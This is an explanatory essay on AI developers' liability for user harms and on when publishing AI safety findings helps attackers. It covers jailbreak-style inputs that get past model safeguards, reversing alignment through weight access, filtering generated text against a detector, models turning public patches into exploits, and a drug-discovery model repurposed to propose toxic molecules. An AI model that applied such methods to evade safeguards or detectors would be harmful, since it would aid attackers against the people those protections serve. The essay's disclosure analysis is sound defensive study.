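A California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend accused him of using ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order protected her until a further hearing and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

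OpenAI relies on different defences when a user attacks other people. Survivors and victims' families have sued it in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later added that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting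 Claims Still Fail*).

These suits depend on what the company had to foresee. OpenAI can foresee that some of its hundreds of millions of users will plan violence, and that may be enough to require general safeguards, but a duty to warn about one person requires evidence about that person. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has rejected a comparison with psychotherapists, who have to report a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). But according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, the company had flagged the alleged attacker's account in 2025 without telling the police. If that is true, OpenAI had more specific evidence in the Canadian case than it admits it had in Florida.

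### Suing over the claim of safety

Eight US states took another approach in October 2026 by suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The suits cite the minimum ages of 12 and 13 that OpenAI gave for its app, and guardrails that are allegedly easy to get around. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes complaints that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general has since asked a court to stop OpenAI from calling the product safe.

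Misuse is a weaker defense in these suits because a consumer-protection court looks at what the company told its customers. If a company advertises a product as safe and mentions the conditions only in its terms of use, customers may reasonably believe it is safe even when those conditions aren't met. The states still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading.

### Dividing the burden

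The main argument for holding developers responsible is that they can foresee and prevent harm on a large scale. A parent sees at most one child's conversations, while a developer can detect a pattern across millions of accounts and change the product for everyone. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, which no parent could have done. A developer can also spread the cost of compensation over all its customers, whereas a criminal who misuses the system may be unable to pay. Terms of use also do little to protect a child or someone with delusions.

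Users, on the other hand, choose the act and know its context, which the model often lacks, as in the phishing example. If developers were liable for every crime committed with their systems, they would probably make those systems refuse many useful requests. A broad duty to report dangerous users would also require a lot of surveillance. Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would flag 99 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not.

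That is a strong objection to reporting every flagged account, but a weaker one to reporting a threat that trained staff have examined and found credible. The argument about context also fails when the user has supplied the context, as Raine allegedly did many times.

Most legal systems allow courts to divide responsibility. If a jury in a US state with comparative fault sets damages at $1 million and finds the injured user 30% responsible, the user receives $700,000. The percentage can reflect the user's age, knowledge and intention, so a frightened child could bear little or none of the blame and an adult fraudster nearly all of it.

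The organisation that deploys a system often has knowledge that neither the developer nor the user has. In the hospital assistant example, the developer can test how often the model gets a dose wrong, the hospital can make sure that a pharmacist checks every dose, and the doctor can enter the right patient's details. A sensible division would make each answerable for the condition they control. If the hospital dropped the pharmacist's check to save money, it would be mainly responsible for the errors that followed. The developer would share the blame if it kept selling the assistant without a warning while knowing that hospitals often dropped the check.

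## When does publishing a safety finding help attackers more than defenders?

A published safety finding can help both defenders and attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine who gains more. They wrote after the dispute over OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. Researchers in that field usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI researchers can assume this custom will work for them.

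The framework covers only how publication affects deliberate misuse. Publication also advances science and helps outsiders hold laboratories to account, so a finding could still be worth publishing even if doing so slightly increased misuse.

### What each side can do with a finding

Publishing a finding helps attackers less if they would have learned it anyway. They might discover it themselves or get it from other attackers, since one skilled group's discovery can reach many people who could not have made it.

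How much a published finding helps attackers also depends on whether they can use it. Some findings contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money, equipment and practical skill. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish because it saves an attacker the most work. Information is also especially hazardous if it can replace another resource that attackers lack.

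Defenders may also already know about a problem. A large technology company with many AI researchers is often more likely than its attackers to discover one without help. Defenders learn nothing new from a warning about an obvious danger, but they can benefit greatly from being told about one of many hidden flaws.

Knowing about a problem doesn't protect anyone by itself. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore add three factors for defenders:

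- How many more people will look for a solution once the finding is public.
- Whether an effective solution exists, which is less likely if the weakness is fundamental to the system.
- How easily the solution spreads. A website's owner can change its code for everyone at once, but somebody has to replace a faulty lock in every building that uses it.

A failure at any of these stages can cancel the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, there is an 80% chance somebody looks for a fix, a 50% chance they find one if they look, and half of the affected users then install it. On average, publication would protect only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of those users.

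### The attackers in the middle

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A state intelligence agency above the zone may already have the knowledge, and a beginner below it may not understand the paper. The invented figures below show the effect:

| Attackers | Number | Chance of a working attack without publication | Chance with publication | Extra attackers able to act |
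|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1,000 | 0% | 2% | 20 |
| Skilled criminals | 40 | 5% | 60% | 22 |
| State agencies | 3 | 85% | 95% | 0.3 |

Each skilled criminal gains far more than each beginner, but the beginners matter almost as much because there are so many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore object to judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. Publishing a finding may do harm even if a hostile state could have worked it out. Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about biology. Scientists can share easily discovered facts widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy discovery could help them, because most may be unable to make it themselves.

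Which attackers a publication helps depends on the type of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps even very capable attackers. Publishing a ready-made attack program helps even people with almost no skill. A single paper can contain several types of knowledge. The central idea mainly helps capable attackers, the code helps those who couldn't have written it, and the trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

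A researcher can give attackers less help by publishing a result without the tools. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* gives similar advice to people who find flaws in the software that screens orders for genetic material. It tells them to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, because demonstrating a threat can create more danger than describing it alone.

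Withholding tools probably protects less than it did in 2020. Shevlane and Dafoe warned then that publishing without code often prompts others to write it, and AI models can now do some of that work. GLM-5.3 can turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which suggests that more people than before can build an attack from a description alone.

### Software, pathogens and models

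The same factors lead to different answers in different fields. The last two columns apply them to weaknesses in AI safeguards, which were not the main concern in 2020.

| | Software flaw | Pathogen result | Weakness in a model the developer hosts | Weakness in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Less often, if it was a hard discovery | Often, if many people test the model | Often, since they can study the model itself |
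| Can they use it? | Varies from easy to very hard | Usually only with laboratory skills and equipment | Often, if they have an account | Yes, if they can run the model |
| Is there a good fix? | Usually, within weeks | Sometimes not for decades | Often for the particular weakness, rarely for the whole class | Perhaps in a new version |
| Does the fix spread easily? | Yes, if updates are automatic | Slowly | Yes, the developer changes its own system | No, old copies remain in use |

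Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. The fix usually removes the flaw completely, and attackers could often have found it themselves.

Pathogens are harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV, and a finding about a similar virus might help an attacker long before it helped a doctor. The possible harm is also greater. When Australian researchers reported in 2001 that a modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice, people feared that someone might do the same with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think the reasons for publishing have to be stronger when the worst case is a threat to civilisation. They add that the threat can also come from nature. Research on how bird flu might start to spread between people could help a malicious scientist, but health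 agencies can also learn from it which changes to watch for in wild viruses.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a risk. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise colleagues by their voices, and it would be disruptive to stop relying on this. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could require monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones.

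This argument is strong for findings about what AI can do to people, such as how convincingly it can imitate them. It is weaker for findings about a hosted model's safeguards, because the developer controls those safeguards and can change them for every user within hours. Much depends on whether the repair also works against methods other than the one reported. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, see no solution in sight for inputs designed to get around a model's training, because there are so many kinds. If they are right, a developer can repair each weakness quickly but will keep having to repair new ones.

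### When someone else may publish soon

Researchers sometimes argue that publishing a risky result does no harm because another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this argument and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Suppose two laboratories have the same finding, no fix exists, and publishing it would add 100 units of harm a year. Each laboratory expects the other to publish, so each concludes that its own paper would add no harm. Both publish, and the harm follows. Each laboratory's prediction was correct only because the other reasoned in the same way. If both had applied Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, they would have withheld the finding and avoided the harm.

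The advice works less well if the other publisher won't follow the rule. If a third group is certain to publish next month, silence by the first two prevents at most one month of harm, or about 8 units. That affects what the first two should do in the meantime. For example, they might warn the developer immediately or prepare a defence to publish on the same day as the third group's finding. A better rule would be to ignore expected publication by groups that might follow the same rule and account for everyone else's.

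Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to ignore the argument that a paper adds little to what is already public. This is a reasonable warning about a long series of papers that each add a little. But the field cannot withdraw earlier papers, and a researcher who disregarded them would overestimate the harm of repeating a well-known fact. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a line of research by what it may lead to is better. GPT-2's critics and defenders could reasonably disagree about how useful its text was to propagandists, but later models soon gave users more control over the generated text.

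### A worked example

The assistant in the earlier uplift model added 20 units of expected harm a year with strong safeguards and 120 with weaker ones. Suppose a researcher discovers a weakness that would reduce the strong safeguards to the weaker level. If the researcher publishes it and the developer fixes it after one month, the expected uplift over the year is

(1/12) × 120 + (11/12) × 20 ≈ 28 units

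If the researcher tells nobody, there is a 50% chance that attackers discover the weakness immediately, and the developer never learns of it. The expected uplift is then

0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 20 = 70 units

Publication is clearly better in this case. But if there is no fix, publication leaves the safeguards weak for the whole year and the uplift is 120, while the uplift from withholding is still 70.

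The comparison therefore depends on two quantities. Let q be the chance that attackers find the weakness without help, and m the number of months before a fix. Withholding gives 20 + 100q, and publication gives 20 + 100m/12, so publication is better if

m/12 < q

The fix has to arrive within six months if q is 50%, and within about 18 days if q is 5%. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel identified much the same two considerations when they studied whether governments should publish information that terrorists might use. They considered how likely the terrorists were to have the information already and how well the government could use openness to find and repair weaknesses.

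A researcher often won't know whether a fix exists. If a fix will arrive either after one month or never, publishing is better when the chance of a fix is above about 55%.

Telling only the developer can be even better. If the developer then fixes the weakness after one month, and attackers still have a 50% chance of finding it immediately, the expected uplift is about 24 units. But a developer may be less likely to act on a private warning than on a published finding. If it ignores the warning, the result is the same as withholding the finding, so private disclosure is better than publication only if the developer is at least 91% likely to act. This threshold assumes that publication would certainly lead to the fix, perhaps because customers would demand it.

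The example makes several other simplifications:

- Attackers who don't find the weakness immediately never find it.
- The fix works completely and creates no new problems.
- The risk rises and falls at once, whereas attempts already under way would make it change gradually.
- Publication does not lead more people to attempt misuse.

The last assumption favours publication. If publicity doubled the number of attempts during the month before the fix, the uplift for the year would be about 45 units instead of 28. That is still below 70, but publication would lose its advantage if attempts doubled and the fix took two months.

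### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. He leaves out false information, whose dangers are more obvious. He does not weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not by itself show that anyone should keep it secret.

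Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can be hazardous, three of which are particularly relevant to safety findings. In a data hazard, the danger comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the details. The most useful part may be learning that something is possible, since others then know their efforts won't be wasted. In an attention hazard, the information is already public, but pointing it out increases the risk.

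A paper made up entirely of published facts can still help attackers by drawing their attention to the most useful ones, which is known as the attention hazard. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to work out which are worth trying. A survey that ranked the most serious weaknesses in AI safeguards would save attackers much of that work, even if every weakness had already been published. Concern alone can have a similar effect. Lewis and colleagues report that American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

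Bostrom also observes that people can create hazards for themselves by producing information that an enemy might obtain. A developer that pays testers to break its safeguards ends up with a list of methods that work. The list could be dangerous even if the developer never publishes it, because someone might steal it or a former tester might disclose it. This risk is a reason to protect the results, but the developer still needs testing to learn where its safeguards fail.

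### When any one group can publish

Several groups often discover the same thing, and it takes only one of them to make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publication even if every group wants only the common good. They assume that each group makes its own estimate of an action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

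P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging that a finding should be published, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 groups, it is about 88%. This can happen even if no group is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the finding is published. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

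The 41% figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 10%. Real research groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which tells each group to become less willing to act alone. Groups could follow it in several ways:

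- They could share their evidence and reasoning. This may not settle the disagreement, though, and sharing may itself spread the dangerous information.
- Each group could assume that its own estimate is the most optimistic and correct for that. In one version of the model, a lone group should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four groups should require an estimate a full standard deviation above it.
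- They could accept a joint decision, such as a majority vote, even if they still disagree with it.

In the example, voting makes a mistaken publication much less likely. If the five groups vote and abide by the result, publication goes ahead only if at least three of them are wrong, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

Giving several groups a veto over publication makes it more likely that a useful paper is wrongly blocked. If a paper needs the approval of five reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, it has a 41% chance of being blocked. A laboratory that requires its legal, security and communications teams all to approve each safety report could therefore suppress too many reports.

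The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that rational people can allow for the unilateralist's curse, so it is not an inherent flaw in collective action. Bostrom and colleagues agree in theory and base their second remedy on this, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation.

A more serious objection is that much progress came from people who defied the majority, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. They also accept that Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, had he followed their principle. They suggest that people may remember the successes of such defiance better than its failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that plenty of pressures already hold people back, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the desire to conform. It concludes that a general rule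 in favour of conformity would slow progress further, and that people who want to stop an action should argue about its particular harms.

This objection is right when most groups are too cautious. Suppose, in the example, that publication would be beneficial but each of the five groups has a 60% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any group can publish alone, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. If publication requires a majority vote, the chance falls to about 32%. Voting is a good remedy when groups are usually right, but in this case it would usually block a beneficial publication.

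It is uncertain which of these describes AI, partly because the model assumes unselfish motives. Academics gain from publishing, which pushes them towards releasing too much, while a company may prefer to keep quiet about a weakness in its own product. The case for deferring to others is strongest for findings that could do great damage and have no fix, because a group can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one.

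### Protective research that helps attackers

Research meant to make AI safer is not necessarily safe to publish, according to the AI researcher Critch. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that no technical field, including alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain how alignment research could increase misuse. A system that ignores its users' wishes is too unreliable to be of much use to a criminal. Alignment methods make systems more predictable and better at following instructions, which helps both honest and dishonest users. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. A person with enough access could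 use the same method to train a model towards harmful behaviour.

Constitutional AI, a related method, replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from another AI model, which makes training cheaper. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its developers as acknowledging that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

How much an attacker gains from a published safety finding depends on their access to the model. An attacker with an ordinary account can only give the model instructions, while one who can retrain it can change how it tends to behave, and one who has its weights can also alter its internal workings. For example, one technique makes a model more honest by adding an internal signal associated with honesty, and an attacker with the weights could add the opposite signal to make it less honest. Publishing alignment methods therefore helps attackers most when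 the weights are public or stolen.

*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues that the better developers align a model with good values, the easier they may make it for adversaries to turn it towards bad ones, because a model that clearly distinguishes good behaviour from bad may be easier to reverse. Its three examples for language models show that the effect is possible but not how large it is. The effect would have to be large to outweigh the benefit of a model that refuses most harmful requests.

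There are good replies to the broader argument too. Developers also train models to be harmless, which works against the added helpfulness, although people have repeatedly found ways around this training. Customers pay for obedient models, so companies would want them even if nobody worked on safety. Another paper on making models follow instructions may therefore add little to what attackers will get anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are mainly concerned with future systems that surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, and they expect the trade-off to be less severe in current systems.

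They also accept that some safety research may avoid the trade-off. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, without changing what the behaviour is. It cannot be misused as directly, and it could even stop people from using hostile inputs to misdirect a model. But a perfectly stable system with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct.

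Knowledge of a protection can also help people defeat it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. The developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, built a detector for such articles. When they discarded the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way, which is a reason not to give it to everyone.

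A developer can explain some of its protections in much more detail than others, because some depend less on secrecy. A filter that works from a fixed list becomes much less effective once the list is public. Revealing which dangerous subjects were removed from a model's training data helps attackers less, because they still have to collect the material and retrain the model.

### The limits of secrecy

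Outsiders need some information to check whether a danger is real. In 2013, researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Other laboratories later tested the organism and found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to assess a risk, since the secrecy had limited how many groups could study the toxin or work on a treatment.

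AI developers make mistakes too, and they have a stake in the results. Readers can see the apparent slip in Clymer and colleagues' formula for uplift only because they published the formula. If a company kept a similar calculation to itself, the same slip could make an assistant look much safer than it was. This is a strong argument for letting some outsiders see the evidence, but not necessarily for showing it to everyone, since a few independent experts could have found that mistake.

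Secrecy can also leave other defenders exposed. If five companies' filters share a weakness and the researcher tells only one company, criminals can still exploit it in the other four. Private warnings can easily miss smaller companies and makers of open-weight models, but a public warning reaches all of them. It also reaches people outside the industry who might find a better solution.

Attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An attacker who notices somebody hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth pursuing. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument about whether to release a finding can be especially harmful, because attackers can learn from it what experts fear most. They advise scientists to consider the danger before starting the work, when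 they can still change the experiment or keep the discussion private.

How well secrecy works also depends on how often attackers can test what it protects. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted military defences with open-source software. An army gains little by publishing the location of its landmines, since outsiders have little to teach it. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and public knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them. A hosted model's filters are similarly hard to keep secret, because anyone with an account can send requests and see which ones the filters block.

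Cryptographers design ciphers to remain secure even when the attacker knows everything except the key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. AI filters have no equivalent of a key, so a developer may have to rebuild a filter if attackers learn how it works. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of working this out, the chance that the filter's design stays secret is about 54% over one year and 16% over three.

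## What does the record of publishing and withholding show?

Most measurements of the effects of disclosure come from software security, where researchers can track hundreds of published flaws and count the attacks on each. The AI record has far fewer cases and consists mostly of single decisions to publish or withhold, where nobody can observe what the other choice would have led to.

### Counting attacks on software

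Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, used data from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers. Because honeypots have no legitimate users, researchers can use them to count attacks that a company might overlook or fail to report. The data covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Arora and colleagues checked the traffic for attacks on 328 known flaws, picked at random from a public database, and found that attackers had tried to use only 44 of them.

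The researchers classed each flaw, in each period, as secret, published without a patch (a software fix), or patched. They then estimated how attacks changed when a flaw moved from one class to another. The answer depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average changes between periods | 0.74 more attacks | 0.48 fewer attacks |
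| Regression that compares each flaw with itself | 0.11 more attacks | 0.17 more attacks |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patching | More attacks | About 31 fewer attacks |

(Attacks are per computer per day.)

The estimates from all three methods show publication increasing attacks, but they differ on the size of the increase and even on whether a patch raises or lowers the number of attacks. The last figure is hard to believe as a typical effect, since published flaws without a patch attracted an average of only 0.45 attacks per computer per day. The estimates are probably unstable because only 153 of the 2,952 observations included any attacks, so a few popular flaws could dominate the results.

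Keeping flaws secret did not prevent attacks on them. Attackers targeted secret flaws in about 17% of observations, compared with 8% for published flaws and 3% for patched ones. These figures don't show that publication protects people, because the patched flaws were mostly old and attackers may have moved on to newer ones. The sample also excluded flaws that were never published, whether or not attackers were using them.

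Patches can help attackers too, because comparing the old and new versions of a program may show where the flaw was. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but only 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues conclude that software makers should think about how quickly users will install a patch as well as when to release it. They also warn that honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation and attacks by an organisation's own staff.

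### Faster attacks and faster repairs

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies. Some of the software flaws they studied had gone through full disclosure, in which the discoverer tells everyone immediately. Others had gone through limited disclosure, now usually called coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer first tells the software's maker or security companies.

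Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more companies, but left the total number of attacks about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra write that attacks also ended sooner. They infer that companies had put defences in place faster, so attackers gave up and turned to other flaws. They do not claim that limited disclosure is the better policy.

The same number of attacks can do more or less harm depending on how many of the targeted companies are still unprotected. Of 1,000 attacks, about 300 succeed if 30% of the targets are unprotected, and about 100 succeed if 10% are. Full disclosure leads to earlier attacks, when fewer companies have had time to prepare, but it also gives companies more reason to hurry. Alerts record attempted attacks whether or not they succeed, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

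The effect of full disclosure was greater when people reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose these periods because security staff have too much to do. This matters more now that AI models can find flaws in bulk. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. If discoverers published them all together, defenders would face a much busier period than any in the study, whose alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's course notes on the paper.

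Disclosure also affects software makers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined how they respond to it. A 2005 version of this research concluded that early disclosure led makers to release patches sooner, and that they were faster with flaws disclosed by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates warnings. Other research from the period found that companies lost market value when somebody disclosed a flaw in their products, which gives them a reason both to fix flaws and to keep quiet about them.

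A theoretical paper from 2004, which Arora and colleagues cite, found that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy. A deadline can push the maker to finish a patch while giving it time to do so. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, made the strongest opposing argument at the time. He argued that the drawbacks of disclosure outweighed its benefits because finding flaws did little to improve software quality. If a program contains thousands of flaws and researchers fix 50 a year, an attacker can use another. The argument is weaker when a program has few flaws left or when researchers tend to find the same ones as attackers.

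### How often coordinated disclosure works

In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) assessed coordinated disclosure using more recent attacks. They rented Amazon servers whose internet addresses changed constantly, and recorded what strangers sent to about 5 million addresses between March 2021 and March 2023. They found attacks on 63 newly published flaws and traced each flaw's history through six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users deploy it, the public learns of the flaw, instructions for exploiting it become public, and attacks begin.

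In a good history, the fix comes before the attacks. Some good histories happen by luck, so the researchers used a score that corrects for this:

skill = (observed frequency − chance frequency) / (1 − chance frequency)

If fixes would come before attacks 50% of the time by chance but actually do so 80% of the time, the skill score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A score of 0 means disclosure does no better than chance, and 1 means the events always happen in the right order.

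Coordinated disclosure was effective only 56% of the time by an earlier measure that counts each success or failure equally. But Pauley and colleagues calculate that existing detection rules, which recognise and block known attacks, would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic. A flaw can count as a failure because of a few early attacks, even if most of the traffic arrived after a defence was available.

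The 95% figure depends on organisations installing new detection rules automatically, which many do not do. It also gives all traffic equal weight, and the early 5% may do disproportionate damage if it includes the most skilled attackers. In December 2021, for example, public discussion of how to fix Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, led to attacks long before many users received a formal warning or a fix. The researchers recommend that software makers involve the companies that write detection rules before announcing a flaw, since organisations can install a rule faster than a software update.

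Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research covering 15 months, in which attackers used flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine months and defenders were ahead for six. Each side was ahead at times whether the code that exploits a flaw or the patch came out first, because some companies always install patches late.

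These studies may be partly out of date. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, the estimated mean time between a patch and the first use of the flaw fell to −7 days in 2025. Attacks therefore came, on average, a week before the patch. This does not show that most attacks come before the patch, because a few flaws that attackers had used in secret for months could pull the mean down. Still, keeping a flaw secret protects nobody from attackers who are already using it. Kutscher does not attribute the fall in the mean to AI, since most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures.

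### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, in February 2019. It had trained four versions but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI withheld the others because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email, or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

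OpenAI delayed the larger versions so that it could study each version before releasing a larger one, and so that everyone else had time to prepare. In May, the company published sample text from all four versions so that researchers could train software to detect it. It also gave four universities access to the larger versions or their outputs. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The other two examined bias and detection.

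Within days of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had mostly reacted negatively. Critics claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

The withheld model was not hard to copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated it and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Leahy's restraint therefore did not keep the model from anyone. Bostrom and colleagues describe this problem, which arises when any one group can publish alone. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy because motivated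 people could replicate the results.

OpenAI staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussions to media coverage of the original announcement. If they are right, OpenAI attracted some of the interest it was worried about by announcing that the model was too dangerous to publish.

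When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Monitoring forums is a reasonable way to find amateurs but is unlikely to detect intelligence agencies. OpenAI knew, however, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Finding no misuse is more reassuring when monitoring would have been likely to detect it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 50% chance that amateurs were misusing GPT-2, and that monitoring would have detected this 80% of the time. Finding nothing would lower the chance of amateur misuse to about 17%. Suppose there was also a 50% chance that a state was misusing it, but monitoring would have detected this only 5% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of state misuse only to about 49%.

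Several explanations fit the absence of visible harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, since people still had to check its output carefully to get consistently convincing messages. The Decoder suggests that the harms failed to appear partly because alternatives were already available. The delay may also have helped by giving platforms and researchers time to prepare. Nobody can separate these explanations, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

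Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought in 2019 that the staged release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Some developers took similar care at the time. Grover's developers released their model in steps, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. However, companies mostly chose to test a model, add safeguards and then release it, and staged release did not become the usual practice.

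The false alarm over GPT-2 is weak evidence about stronger models such as Mythos Preview. OpenAI itself expected in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow over time. In 2019 it was predicting what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic had measured results when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while the previous model did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

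### Toxic molecules and DNA orders

Two cases from biology show how much depends on whether anyone can repair the weakness. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the researchers took a model that normally helped them avoid toxic compounds and had it look for them instead. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

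The company made none of the molecules, so its result is a model's prediction and does not show how many would be toxic, stable or possible to produce. The researchers presented their work to specialists at the conference before writing about it for a wider audience, and did not publish the list of molecules.

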